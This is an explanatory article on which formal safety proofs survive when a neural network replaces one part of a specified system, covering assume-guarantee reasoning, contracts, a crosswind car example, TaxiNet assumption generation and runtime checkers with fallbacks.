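# Which guarantees survive when a neural network replaces one part of a specified system

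## Specified systems, learned parts and conditional proofs

A specified system is one whose designers have described its parts and their interactions precisely enough to prove things about it. Many vehicle controllers and numerical algorithms are specified systems. A proof might show that a car never leaves its lane, or that an algorithm's error never grows. Engineers now often replace one part of such a system with a neural network, because a network can learn a more complex strategy and still run fast enough for real-time use. Whether the original proof still holds depends on which properties of the old part it used and whether the network has them.

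The slot is the place in the system that the network fills. Everything around the slot stays as the designers specified it.

In a lane-keeping controller, a network might replace the formula that computes a steering correction. The software reads the car's position at fixed intervals and adds the correction to the car's sideways velocity. The equations of motion, the sensor model and the addition stay the same.

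Gradient descent is an optimizer that searches for the lowest value of a function h by repeating the step x_new = x − α∇h(x). The gradient ∇h(x) is the direction in which h rises most steeply, and the step size α is a positive number. An engineer who thinks a fixed α is wasteful can replace it with N(x), the output of a network that takes the current point x as input.

An objective is a score that a program minimises or maximises. Suppose a route planner picks the route with the lowest score, and the score is the travel time plus a penalty of 10 hours for any route through a closed area. If every travel time is between 1 and 6 hours and at least one route is open, the planner never enters a closed area, because the worst open route scores 6 and the best closed one scores 11. If a neural network estimates the travel times instead, this guarantee still holds as long as the estimates for any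 two routes differ by less than 10 hours, even if they are inaccurate. But if the network estimates 20 hours for the only open route and 5 for a closed one, the planner enters a closed area, because the open route scores 20 and the closed one scores 15.

### Training, loops and invariants

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic that use numerical parameters, sometimes millions of them. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the desired ones. A low loss is evidence about the network's average behaviour on inputs that resemble the examples. It does not establish what the network will output for any particular input outside those examples, whereas safety proofs usually make a claim about every input.

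Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Weather or a new camera can cause it. The network itself can also cause it if it runs in a closed loop, where its outputs change its later inputs. For example, a steering network that errs slightly to the left moves the car to positions that were rare in the training examples, where its next error may be larger.

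The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a difference between two inputs. If a network's constant is 5, a sensor error of 0.1 moves its output by at most 0.5. The standard proof for gradient descent also uses this constant. If the gradient of h, the function being minimized, has Lipschitz constant L, then any step size strictly between 0 and 2/L lowers h unless the gradient is zero.

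That proof supplies an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. "The value of h is no higher than where the search began" is true at the first point and each step keeps it true, so it holds however long the search runs. Invariants for large systems are long and complicated because every transition has to preserve them. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) proposes finding a smaller invariant for each component, which only that component's own transitions need to preserve.

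### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Few components behave well in all surroundings, which is a long-standing problem for proofs that are split by component. Assume-guarantee reasoning addresses it by proving properties of each component under a stated assumption about the rest of the system. The method generalises the pre- and postconditions of sequential programs, which describe what must be true before a program starts and what will be true when it ends. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) specified each process in a message-passing network by a similar pair of assertions.

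Programs that share memory are harder to prove correct, because one can change a value while another is using it. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) introduced a rely-condition, which records what interference a program may assume, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the interference it may cause. Earlier methods proved each finished component correct separately and then checked that no component invalidated another's proof. Jones objected that this last check could expose a wrong assumption after people had already built on it. With both conditions in the specification, each stage of development uses only what it inherits from the previous stage. The same reasoning applies to a network that a team expects to retrain every few months.

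*In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (Pnueli, 1985) gave the idea its usual logical form, a triple of assumption, component and property. *Model Checking and Modular Verification* (Grumberg and Long, 1994) defines the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. A typical proof shows ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for one component and shows that the other, M′, guarantees A without any assumption, written ⟨true⟩ M′ ⟨A⟩. M and M′ together then satisfy P.

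Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply this pattern to an automatic braking system in which a network classifies traffic lights. The property to prove is that the car stops within three seconds of a red light. The first part of the proof shows that the brakes and vehicle meet this limit if the classifier outputs "red". For the second part, they group nearby training images that share a label, then use a solver to check that the network gives that label to every image in the region around each group. The combined proof therefore covers only images inside the checked regions. For all other images, they recommend a guard that runs while the car is driving and triggers a fail-safe action.

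The braking proof runs in one direction, from classifier to brakes. In a closed loop, each part's assumption is the other part's guarantee, so the reasoning looks circular. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) shows when such reasoning is sound. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a simple example, in which two processes each copy the other's variable and both variables start at 0. Each process guarantees that its variable is always 0 if the other's is. It follows correctly that both stay at 0, because the first process to change its variable would break its guarantee before its assumption had failed. If "is always 0" is replaced with "eventually equals 1", both processes still meet their specifications, but the variables stay at 0 forever. The argument works for "always 0" because that is a safety property, which can fail only at some definite moment.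 It fails for "eventually 1" because that is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen in the end and so is not violated at any particular moment.

The 1993 theorem therefore requires the assumptions to be safety properties, though the guarantees may include liveness. Abadi and Lamport later found the plain specification "if E then M" too weak, because a system can break its guarantee M first and still satisfy the specification if the environment later breaks the assumption E. They replaced it with the requirement that M stay true at least one step longer than E. For a network in a loop, this amounts to an induction in which the output is acceptable while the inputs are still in range, and an acceptable output keeps the next inputs in range.

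### Contracts, including empty ones

A contract is a pair of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component gives when the assumption holds. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define it with sets. A run is a complete history of the values of all the variables. The assumption A and the guarantee G are each a set of runs, and so is the component M. Then M satisfies the contract (A, G) exactly when

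M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when every run of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Runs outside A are unrestricted.

If A is false in every run, the set A is empty. M ∩ A is then empty too, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, every component satisfies the contract, including a network with random parameters. For example, "If the car is both stationary and travelling at 100 km/h, the network keeps it in its lane" is true of every steering network, so it gives no reason to trust any of them. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) calls a contract compatible if some environment can meet its assumption, and a check for compatibility catches this case.

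Checking that an assumption can be satisfied does not show whether it is too narrow. Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved 177 region contracts, of which 125 exclude every wrong advisory and 52 exclude only particular wrong ones. One contract guarantees the output "clear of conflict" for all inputs within 0.28 of a given point, on normalised scales. This is a real result with a satisfiable assumption, but its value to an operator depends on how often real encounters fall inside the region, which the proof does not establish.

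### The two-part rule

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, state the rule that connects a network to a system-level proof. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the conventional software around it and W a model of the physical world. Φ is the property that the system should have; in their main example it is that a car in a crosswind stays on the road. Starting from Φ, an engineer derives a component specification ψ, a property of whatever fills the slot that is enough for the system-level proof to go through. Two proofs remain:

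1. ψ(N)
2. for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

Together they give Φ(W(S(N))), since N is one of the functions that the second statement covers.

Gradient descent with a learned step size shows the division of labour. Let Φ be "h never rises" and let ψ(f) be "0 < f(x) < 2/L at every point x". For the second proof, the standard inequality is

h(x − α∇h(x)) ≤ h(x) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇h(x)‖².

With α = f(x), the factor in brackets is positive whenever f(x) is below 2/L, so the right-hand side is at most h(x), at every point and for every f that satisfies ψ. This holds even if f varies erratically or gives very small steps. The argument uses only ψ(f) and doesn't depend on parameters, training data or layers. A mathematician can therefore finish it before anyone has trained a network, and after retraining only the first proof needs repeating.

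The split also suits the available tools. Solvers built for neural networks can check bounds on outputs but cannot handle much physics. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person constructs a proof and the machine checks it, can handle the physics but not a large table of learned numbers. Daggitt and colleagues note that tools that analyse the network and its surroundings together usually give guarantees only for a limited period. When ψ stands in for the network, the rest of the proof can use an invariant to cover unlimited time.

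The hard part is choosing a ψ that is strong enough for the second proof but weak enough for a trained network to meet. The condition 0 < f(x) < 2/L, for instance, is enough to prove that h never rises but not that the search reaches the minimum, because a network whose steps shrink too quickly satisfies it and still stalls on the way. In contract theory, the loosest specification that would suffice for the missing component is called the quotient, and it is derived from a contract for the whole system and one for the existing parts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that computes the quotient for specifications made of linear inequalities. When composing contracts, however, the tool rejects two components that drive each other's inputs if the assumptions of both depend on those inputs. This is the closed-loop case, where an engineer still has to supply the induction.

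The rule gives some protection against empty contracts. If no function satisfies ψ, the second proof is trivial but the first is impossible. If every function does, the first is trivial but the second has to establish Φ for all functions. Neither proof detects an assumption inside Φ that never holds in practice. If Φ is "if the wind never changes, the car stays on the road", both proofs can be correct and the result still useless on any real road.

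### From the model to the deployed system

W is a set of equations, so even a perfect pair of proofs establishes something about equations. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, make the gap explicit with four ingredients: a real system w, the conditions e in which it operates, a model m, and offline artifacts x such as training data or a trained network. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and the artifacts, (m, x). An operational guarantee G is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real conditions, (w, e). An assumption A is a statement about all four together, and it has to be one that could be true and could be false. Their linking rule is

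(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G).

A proof supplies the first term on the left. The second is a factual assumption, which needs evidence from the world. Stating an assumption does not make it true. In an example from Abadi and Lamport's 1993 paper, a specification may assume that the user presses one key at a time, but the system cannot prevent the user from pressing two at once.

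Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that spans all four ingredients. It means that the observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. The evidence for ψ determines how much the guarantee depends on this assumption. If a solver has proved ψ for every input in a range, the distribution of inputs within the range does not matter, and the remaining assumptions concern the range, the sensors and the accuracy of W. If the evidence is a good score on test data, a shift in the input distribution can remove all support for the guarantee.

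### Three verdicts on an old proof

Checking an old proof against a new network can lead to one of three conclusions. The most favorable is that the guarantee is unconditional in the network, meaning it holds for every function that could replace the part, however badly trained. Suppose the program around the step-size network forces each output into the interval from 0.1/L to 1.9/L before using it. Then h never rises, whatever the network computes, so nobody needs to examine the training. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions about the rest of the system, including that L is correct.

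More often the guarantee holds if the network has some property ψ, and the result is usable only if someone has written ψ down. For example, when nothing forces the network's output N(x) into the required interval, the guarantee that h never rises depends on 0 < N(x) < 2/L, and we can be no more confident in the guarantee than in that condition.

The proof can also be lost because nobody has found a ψ that both suffices for the system-level argument and can be established for the network. This would happen if the engineer let a network propose the whole next point, with no restriction on where it may lie and no bound on its error. The descent inequality could then not be applied, and any case for the system would have to rest on other evidence. Losing the proof does not show that the system is unsafe, since ψ is only a sufficient condition and a network that violates it may still perform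 well.

Each verdict applies to one guarantee, so the same network can get different verdicts for different guarantees. If a network estimates the travel times, the planner is still guaranteed to avoid closed areas as long as no two estimates differ by 10 hours or more. If the old planner was also proved to pick the fastest open route, that proof relied on the travel times ranking the routes correctly, which probably nobody can show for a network trained on past traffic.

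## Working out what the old proof needs from the replaced part

An old proof rarely comes with a list of what it needs from each part of the system. An engineer who wants to put a network in one of the slots has to extract that list, which takes five steps:

1. Write out the theorem in full, including every assumption about the surroundings and the length of time it covers.
2. Replace the old part with a symbol f that could stand for any function with the same inputs and outputs.
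3. Read the proof again and mark every line that no longer follows.
4. Beside each marked line, write the loosest condition on f that makes it follow again. Together these conditions are ψ.
5. Repeat the whole proof for an arbitrary f that satisfies ψ, and find at least one function that does satisfy it.

Step 4 takes the most judgment, because old proofs often assume more than they need. For example, if a gradient-descent program always used the step size 1/L, its proof may substitute that value and simplify. The inequality behind the marked line holds for every step size between 0 and 2/L, so the condition to write down is that f lies in this range. The simplified line seems to require "f equals 1/L", which would leave a network nothing to learn.

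A proof assistant can do the marking. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that declares the network as a postulate, a name with a type but no definition, and supplies ψ as the only fact about it. The assistant then rejects any line that relies on some other property of the old part.

### A car in a crosswind

*The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) presents a machine-checked proof about a short program that steers a vehicle along a straight course in a changing wind. The proof shows that the vehicle never gets more than three units from the course, and that it returns to the course if the wind stays steady for at least four sampling intervals. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network and proved the three-unit limit for a car with an imperfect sensor.

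In Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial on the same car, the road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it while its distance from the centre line is at most 3. The theorem is that if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, the car stays on the road for any number of steps.

All motion in the model is sideways. At each step the wind speed w changes, and the car's position p changes by its velocity v plus the new wind speed. The sensor then reports the new position. The network receives this latest reading, x0, and the previous one, x1, and the software adds the network's output to the velocity. With f in the network's place, this gives

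p_next = p_now + v_now + w_next

v_now = v_prev + f(x0, x1).

The car reached its current position by the same rule, so p_now − p_prev equals v_prev + w_now. Substituting this into the first equation removes the velocity:

p_next = (2·p_now − p_prev) + (w_next − w_now) + f(x0, x1).

The bracket 2·p_now − p_prev is where the car would end up if it repeated its last movement. For example, a car that has moved from 1 to 1.5 would go on to 2. The theorem requires p_next to lie between −3 and 3. The line that concludes this is the one to mark, because it can't be justified without knowing f.

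An ideal output would cancel the bracket and bring the car back to the centre in one step. The network has only the readings, so the best it can do is x1 − 2·x0. Call the difference between its actual output and x1 − 2·x0 the deviation. Each reading is a true position plus a sensor error, so the positions cancel and only errors remain:

p_next = (wind shift) − 2·(latest sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + (deviation).

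The wind shift contributes at most 1, the latest error at most 0.5 and the previous error at most 0.25, which adds up to 1.75. The road allows 3, so the deviation may use the remaining 1.25. Readings taken on the road are at most 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 in size, so the condition only has to cover readings in that range. This gives the ψ that Daggitt and colleagues use:

if |x0| ≤ 3.25 and |x1| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x0, x1) − (x1 − 2·x0)| < 1.25.

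With this bound, the next position is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 in absolute value. For the readings 1 and 1.5, the ideal output is −2, and ψ allows any output between −3.25 and −0.75.

### How much freedom ψ leaves

A network that matched the ideal formula exactly would keep the car within 1.75 of the centre, so the 1.25 in ψ is how far a trained network may deviate from that formula. A deviation bound of 1.5 breaks the proof, because the sum becomes 3.25. The guarantee itself can also fail under that bound. Suppose the output is always 1.4 above the ideal and the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air. If the sensor reads 0.25 too high after the first step and 0.25 too low after the second, and the wind then rises by 1, the car is at 3.15 after the third step.

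The margin depends on the rest of the system and equals 3 − 1 − 3 × (largest sensor error), so a sensor accurate to 0.1 would raise it from 1.25 to 1.7. With sensor errors of up to 0.7, the margin would be negative, and even the ideal formula could put the car at 3.1. Step 5 of the procedure detects this case, because no function could then satisfy the condition.

ψ is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a network matches the ideal formula exactly for readings up to 2 and gives wild outputs beyond that. It violates ψ, yet the car never gets further than 1.75 from the centre, its readings never exceed 2, and the wild outputs never occur. The same argument works for any bound b up to 1.25. If the deviation is less than b for all readings up to 2 + b, the car stays within 1.75 + b. An engineer whose network is accurate near the centre but poor near the edges could therefore choose b = 0.5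 and ask for accuracy only on readings up to 2.5.

The program that Boyer, Green and Moore proved safe would fail ψ too. In a notebook by Imandra, which makes another theorem prover, the rebuilt proof gives the program only the signs of the latest and previous positions, so the program must respond identically to a move from −1 to 1 and a move from −1 to 3. The ideal outputs for these moves are −3 and −7, and no single number is within 1.25 of both. The original program is safe in its own model, which has whole-number positions and exact readings, but for reasons that ψ does not capture. A condition extracted from a proof therefore depends on how someone chose to prove the theorem, as well as on the theorem itself.

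What the proof needs from the network also depends on the theorem. Boyer, Green and Moore's second result, that the car returns to its course in a steady wind, does not follow from ψ. With a steady wind and a perfect sensor, the formula for the car's next position reduces to the network's deviation from the ideal output. A network whose output is always 1.2 above the ideal satisfies ψ but holds the car 1.2 units off centre for as long as the wind is steady. To recover the original result, the deviation would have to shrink to zero, which is hard for a trained network to achieve. A weaker result survives, because a deviation below b brings the car to within b of the centre.

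The proof uses positions on the road, but the network in *Vehicle* receives rescaled inputs, (x + 4)/8, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. The network and this rescaling together must satisfy ψ. If the deployed software rescales differently, a correct proof about the network's raw inputs no longer guarantees anything about the car.

*Vehicle* calls the car a toy scenario, and the extraction is unusually easy because one substitution removes every position and velocity, leaving a single inequality. A real car has more complicated dynamics and other goals, such as reaching waypoints and avoiding obstacles, so the marked lines would probably leave many interacting conditions.

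### Circular reasoning and the time step

ψ limits the network's output only when the readings are within 3.25. The readings are within 3.25 only if the car is on the road, and the car is on the road only if the network's earlier outputs were good enough. The argument seems to assume what it is meant to prove.

The word "earlier" is what saves it. The output at one step affects the position at the next step and has no effect on the readings that produced it. This allows a proof by induction, which needs an invariant. "The car is on the road" is too weak to serve as one, because a car on the road with a sideways velocity of 10 will not be there a step later. A suitable invariant has three parts:

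- the car's position is at most 3 in size
- the latest reading is within 0.25 of that position
- the position that the car would reach next if the wind did not change, p + v + w, is less than 2 in size.

All three are true at the start if the car is at rest on the centre line in still air with a reading of 0. Suppose they are true at some step. The wind then changes by at most 1, so the next position is less than 3 in size and the new reading is less than 3.25. Both readings the network receives are therefore in range, so ψ applies. The new value of p + v + w equals the next position minus the wind shift, so it is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2 in size. The invariant is therefore true again, and the car stays on the road however long it drives.

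Imandra's notebook uses an invariant with the same margin for the original program. It lists thirteen "good" combinations of position and total sideways speed, and in each the sum of the two numbers is between -2 and 2. A one-unit change in the wind can then take the vehicle to 3 or -3, but no further.

Without the time step, the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose two components set their variables c and d at the same instant, one by the rule c = d and the other by d = c. Then c is 0 if d is 0, and d is 0 if c is 0. Reasoning in a circle, we would conclude that both are 0, but c = d = 5 also satisfies both rules. The two processes in Abadi and Lamport's example avoid this problem because both start at 0 and each copies the other's earlier value.

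*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) compares its rule that a guarantee must outlast its assumption by one step with a weaker rule, under which the guarantee only has to last as long as the assumption. If c and d each have to stay at 0 only as long as the other does, both can jump from 0 to 5 at the same step without either breaking its specification. Under the stronger rule, each must still be 0 at the step where the other first changes, so neither can ever change. The stronger rule also makes each component responsible for its initial value without any assumption, which gives the induction its starting point.

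A sampled controller meets this requirement because its output takes effect at the next sample. A simplified model can remove this delay, for instance if a designer treats the controller as instantaneous and solves for the reading and the output together. A car 50 units off the road with an arbitrary output would then satisfy both "if the reading is in range, the output is good" and "if the output is good, the reading is in range".

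Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants*, found the same error in a natural way of checking computer networks one router at a time. In their example, router w announces a route with preference 100. Router v marks it as internal and passes it to router d, which forwards only marked routes to router e. A user wrongly describes v and d as having only unmarked routes with preference 200. Routers choose the route with the highest preference, so if d offered v a route that fits this description, v would choose it over the one from w and fit the description too. Likewise, d would fit the description if v offered it such a route. Both checks therefore succeed, even though no router ever created a route with preference 200. Together they imply that e never receives the route from w, but in a simulation e receives it at the third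 step.

They fix this by describing what route each router may have at every time step. At step 0, v and d have no route, so the false description fails immediately. If the user changes it to "preference 200 or no route", it fails at step 1, when v can choose only the route from w. The method remains fast despite the added detail. Their tool checked a network of 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a 96-core machine, while a tool that analyses the whole network at once had not finished checking a network of 80 routers after two hours.

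No rule for circular arguments covers every case. In *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, Maier (2003) considers two components that don't restrict their behaviour at all, and uses the same property P as both the assumption and the guarantee for each. "If P, then P" is true of each component, so an unrestricted circular rule would prove that the system has P even though nothing in the system ensures it. Sound rules therefore add a side condition, which researchers usually justify by induction. Maier proved that, for most kinds of property engineers care about, a side condition that examines each component separately must exclude some arguments whose conclusions are true. If an engineer's induction fails, the loop may therefore still be safe, but the engineer may have to analyse both sides together to show it.

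### Generating the condition for a vision network

The car's network receives two numbers, so a person can write ψ as an inequality. Writing ψ for a network that receives camera images is much harder, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a taxiway from 2 metres left of its centre line. *Vehicle* describes its method as hard to apply to computer vision for this reason. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by leaving out the images and analysing the rest of the system to compute which sequences of network outputs would keep it safe.

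The result is a weakest assumption, the counterpart of the quotient in contract theory. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2013) defines it by two properties. It is safe, meaning that the system has the desired property whenever the missing component satisfies the assumption. It is also permissive, meaning that every component that gives the system the desired property satisfies the assumption. The car's ψ is safe but not permissive, since it rejects the network that is exact up to 2 and wildly inaccurate above it. If a network fails to satisfy a weakest assumption, the modelled system can violate the property, which doesn't follow from failing a hand-made ψ.

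An algorithm can construct such an assumption for any component with finitely many states and any safety property. Păsăreanu and colleagues start from a finite model of the controller and the vehicle, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong at any time. The algorithm marks every state that breaks a safety limit, then works backwards. If the system can move from some state to a marked one before the network produces another estimate, no estimate can prevent the violation, so the algorithm marks that state too.

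The algorithm then merges states that look the same from the outside, and marks a merged state if any of its members is marked. Finally, it deletes the marked states and every transition into them. The paths of the smaller state machine that remains are the safe sequences. The algorithm doesn't restrict sequences that the rest of the system can never produce.

The case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. With perfect estimates, the modelled system meets both limits, so any violation must come from perception errors.

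The simplest version of the model divides the distance into three ranges (left, middle and right) and the angle into three. The network then has nine possible outputs, but the controller can only go straight, turn left or turn right. Replacing one estimate with another that leads to the same command doesn't affect safety.

This lets a tester derive requirements that apply to single images and tolerate harmless mistakes. If the aircraft is in the right-hand range and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. The network may then report the true state, the middle range with a heading to the right, or the right-hand range with a straight heading, because the controller turns left in all three cases. An ordinary accuracy test would count two of these answers as errors. A tester can apply the requirement to any image whose true position is known. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest also using it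 in training, though they have not tried this.

The generated assumptions are small compared with the models they come from:

| Distance ranges | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

These assumptions refer only to the network's estimates, because the true position is not available while the aircraft is moving. A runtime monitor can therefore track the sequence of estimates and abort when the next one violates an assumption. In the model, the aircraft with this monitor never breaks either limit, whatever the network outputs.

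The guarantee depends heavily on the model of the aircraft, however. In the published version, the aircraft starts in the middle range pointing straight ahead, and each command moves it in exactly one way, so a monitor can compute its position from the commands alone. The seven states of the smallest assumption correspond to the seven combinations of range and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. If a gust or a slippery surface moved the aircraft differently, the monitor's computed position would be wrong.

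The method can also fail to produce anything useful. Suppose the aircraft might start at the right edge pointing right or at the left edge pointing left, and the software doesn't know which. Only a left turn is safe in the first case and only a right turn in the second, so no estimate is safe in both, and the assumption forbids them all. Letting the assumption refer to the true position would fix this, but the monitor would then need another sensor to supply it.

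Even when an assumption is usable, enforcing it may interrupt the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake. In one set of their figures, when the aircraft was in the right-hand range, the network placed it in the middle 39.8% of the time. They then calculated how likely the network is to violate the assumption over runs of different lengths. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. This is expected if each step carries some risk. At a constant 0.1% per step, for example, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is about 63%. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe by aborting, so an operator also needs to know what happens after an abort.

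Computing the assumption does not show that the network satisfies it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider proving this infeasible, since it would require a mathematical model of the camera, the lighting and everything else that affects an image. Computing the assumption may also become infeasible, because the number of states grows quickly as engineers add detail to the system model. In the case study, going from 51 distance ranges to 101 roughly quadrupled the number of states and made the computation 28 times slower.

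## Checking each output and falling back when it fails

When the taxiing aircraft's monitor aborts, something else must take over. In a complete design, the network proposes an output, a checker accepts or rejects it, and a fallback acts whenever the checker rejects it. The checker is a runtime monitor, a program that checks a condition while the system runs. The fallback has its own proof and is often the part that the network replaced or something simpler, such as full braking.

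### Why safety holds for every network

Let I be an invariant that only safe states satisfy. The designers have to prove two facts about the parts around the network:

1. If the checker accepts an output in a state that satisfies I, applying that output keeps the system safe until the next decision and leaves it in a state that satisfies I.
2. In every state that satisfies I, the fallback's output does the same.

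Suppose the system starts in a state that satisfies I. At each decision it applies either an output that the checker accepted or the fallback's output. In both cases it stays safe until the next decision, when its state again satisfies I. By induction, it stays safe for as long as it runs.

Neither fact depends on the network, so the guarantee is unconditional in the network. In terms of the two-part rule, the slot now holds the network together with its checker and fallback, and this combination satisfies ψ whatever the network computes, even if its parameters are random or an attacker has replaced it. The program that forces a learned step size into the interval from 0.1/L to 1.9/L is a simple version of this design that merges the checker and the fallback into one operation.

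The design is practical because checking an output is often much easier than finding a good one. A network that drives a car may have to account for comfort, energy use and other traffic, while its checker may only have to evaluate an inequality.

### Adaptive cruise control

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) works through an example in which one car follows another along a straight lane. The car in front drives at a constant speed. The controller of the car behind chooses an acceleration at least once every T seconds, and the gap between the cars must never close.

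The approach starts from a control envelope, which gives a set of safe actions for each state and leaves the choice among them open. For one car following another, g is the gap between them, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, a is the acceleration of the car behind, and B is its strongest braking. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before it stops closing, so the invariant is g > v²/(2B). At a closing speed of 10 m/s with braking at 5 m/s², the gap must be more than 10 m.

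A proposed acceleration is safe if the car can follow it for T seconds and still have room to brake:

g > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

The first two terms on the right give the distance by which the gap shrinks before the next decision. The last term is the braking distance from the new closing speed. Suppose the car is closing at 10 m/s and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s. The gap shrinks by 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 m and the closing speed rises to 11 m/s, from which braking takes 121/10 = 12.1 m. The checker therefore accepts the proposal only if the gap is more than 17.35 m. Other proposals need less room:

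| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Gap lost in 0.5 s (m) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Gap must exceed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.25 | 12.1 | 17.35 |
| 1 | 5.125 | 11.025 | 16.15 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| −2 | 4.75 | 8.1 | 12.85 |
| −5 | 4.375 | 5.625 | 10 |

The last row is the fallback. Its limit is 10 m at every speed, which is exactly what the invariant guarantees, because full braking reduces the gap and the braking distance by the same amount. The fallback is therefore safe in every state that satisfies the invariant.

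The inequality describes the situation at the end of the interval, but the cars can collide before then. Suppose the gap is 0.16 m, the closing speed is 1 m/s and the network proposes to brake at 3 m/s². The formula for the gap gives 0.035 m and growing after 0.5 s, and the inequality holds. But the same formula gives zero after about 0.27 s, when the cars would collide. For proposals that would stop the gap from closing partway through the interval, the envelope therefore also requires g to be more than v²/(2|a|). Here that is 0.167 m, so the checker rejects the proposal.

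Engineers do not have to write such a checker by hand. ModelPlex is a method that derives it automatically from the proved model, as a formula that relates the values before a decision to the values after it. For the cruise control, the formula accepts an acceleration a if one of these is true:

- a = −B
- a = 0 and g > vT + v²/(2B)
- a lies between −B and the largest allowed acceleration, the inequality for a general acceleration holds, and so does the further condition on the gap within the interval.

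*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) places this monitor between the controller and the actuators, the parts that carry out its commands. A command that fails the check never reaches the brakes or the engine. This arrangement resembles Simplex, a monitoring design from 1998, but a ModelPlex monitor comes with a proof that its formula matches the model. ModelPlex can also produce a second monitor, which compares the car's observed motion with the model's equations.

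Engineers can also test a trained network against the same formula before deployment, as Teuber and colleagues do. One of their retrained networks passed everywhere except in a small region with gaps of at most 8 cm, where they suggest using emergency braking as a backup. A checker and fallback can therefore handle the cases that an earlier proof about the network does not cover.

### Learned optimizers with a classical backup

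If a network proposes the whole next point in an optimizer, the descent inequality no longer applies, but a checker can still secure convergence. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses one for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one.

Their fallback is a classical method such as gradient descent. Let T(x) be the point to which that method would move from x. The distance between x and T(x) is the residual, which is zero exactly when x is a solution. A program can compute it without knowing where the solution lies. At each step the checker calculates the residual of the network's proposed point y and accepts y if

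‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ cμ,

where c is a constant below 1 and μ is a reference value based on the residuals of earlier points. Otherwise the optimizer moves from its current point x to T(x).

For example, suppose the classical method is gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 and the objective is to minimize x²/2. Each step halves x, so the residual is |x|/2. If the search starts at x = 8, the first reference value is 4. With c = 0.9, the checker accepts any y with a residual of at most 3.6, which means any y from −7.2 to 7.2. It would accept a proposal of 1 but reject −20, and the optimizer would then move to 4 instead.

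The points approach the set of solutions whatever the network proposes. If the checker accepts only finitely many proposals, the optimizer runs the classical method after the last of them, and that method converges from any starting point. If the checker accepts infinitely many, the rule for updating μ drives μ to zero, so the residuals of the accepted points also go to zero, and the classical steps in between never increase the residual. The theorem also assumes that residuals grow without limit far from the origin, so the search cannot drift away forever while its residual shrinks.

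The checker compares a proposal with the reference value, which may lag behind the latest residual. Heaton and colleagues allow this lag because some learned optimizers reach a better final answer by getting temporarily worse. The checker rejects these useful steps if the reference follows the latest residual too closely, but the search may oscillate and converge slowly if the reference lags too far behind.

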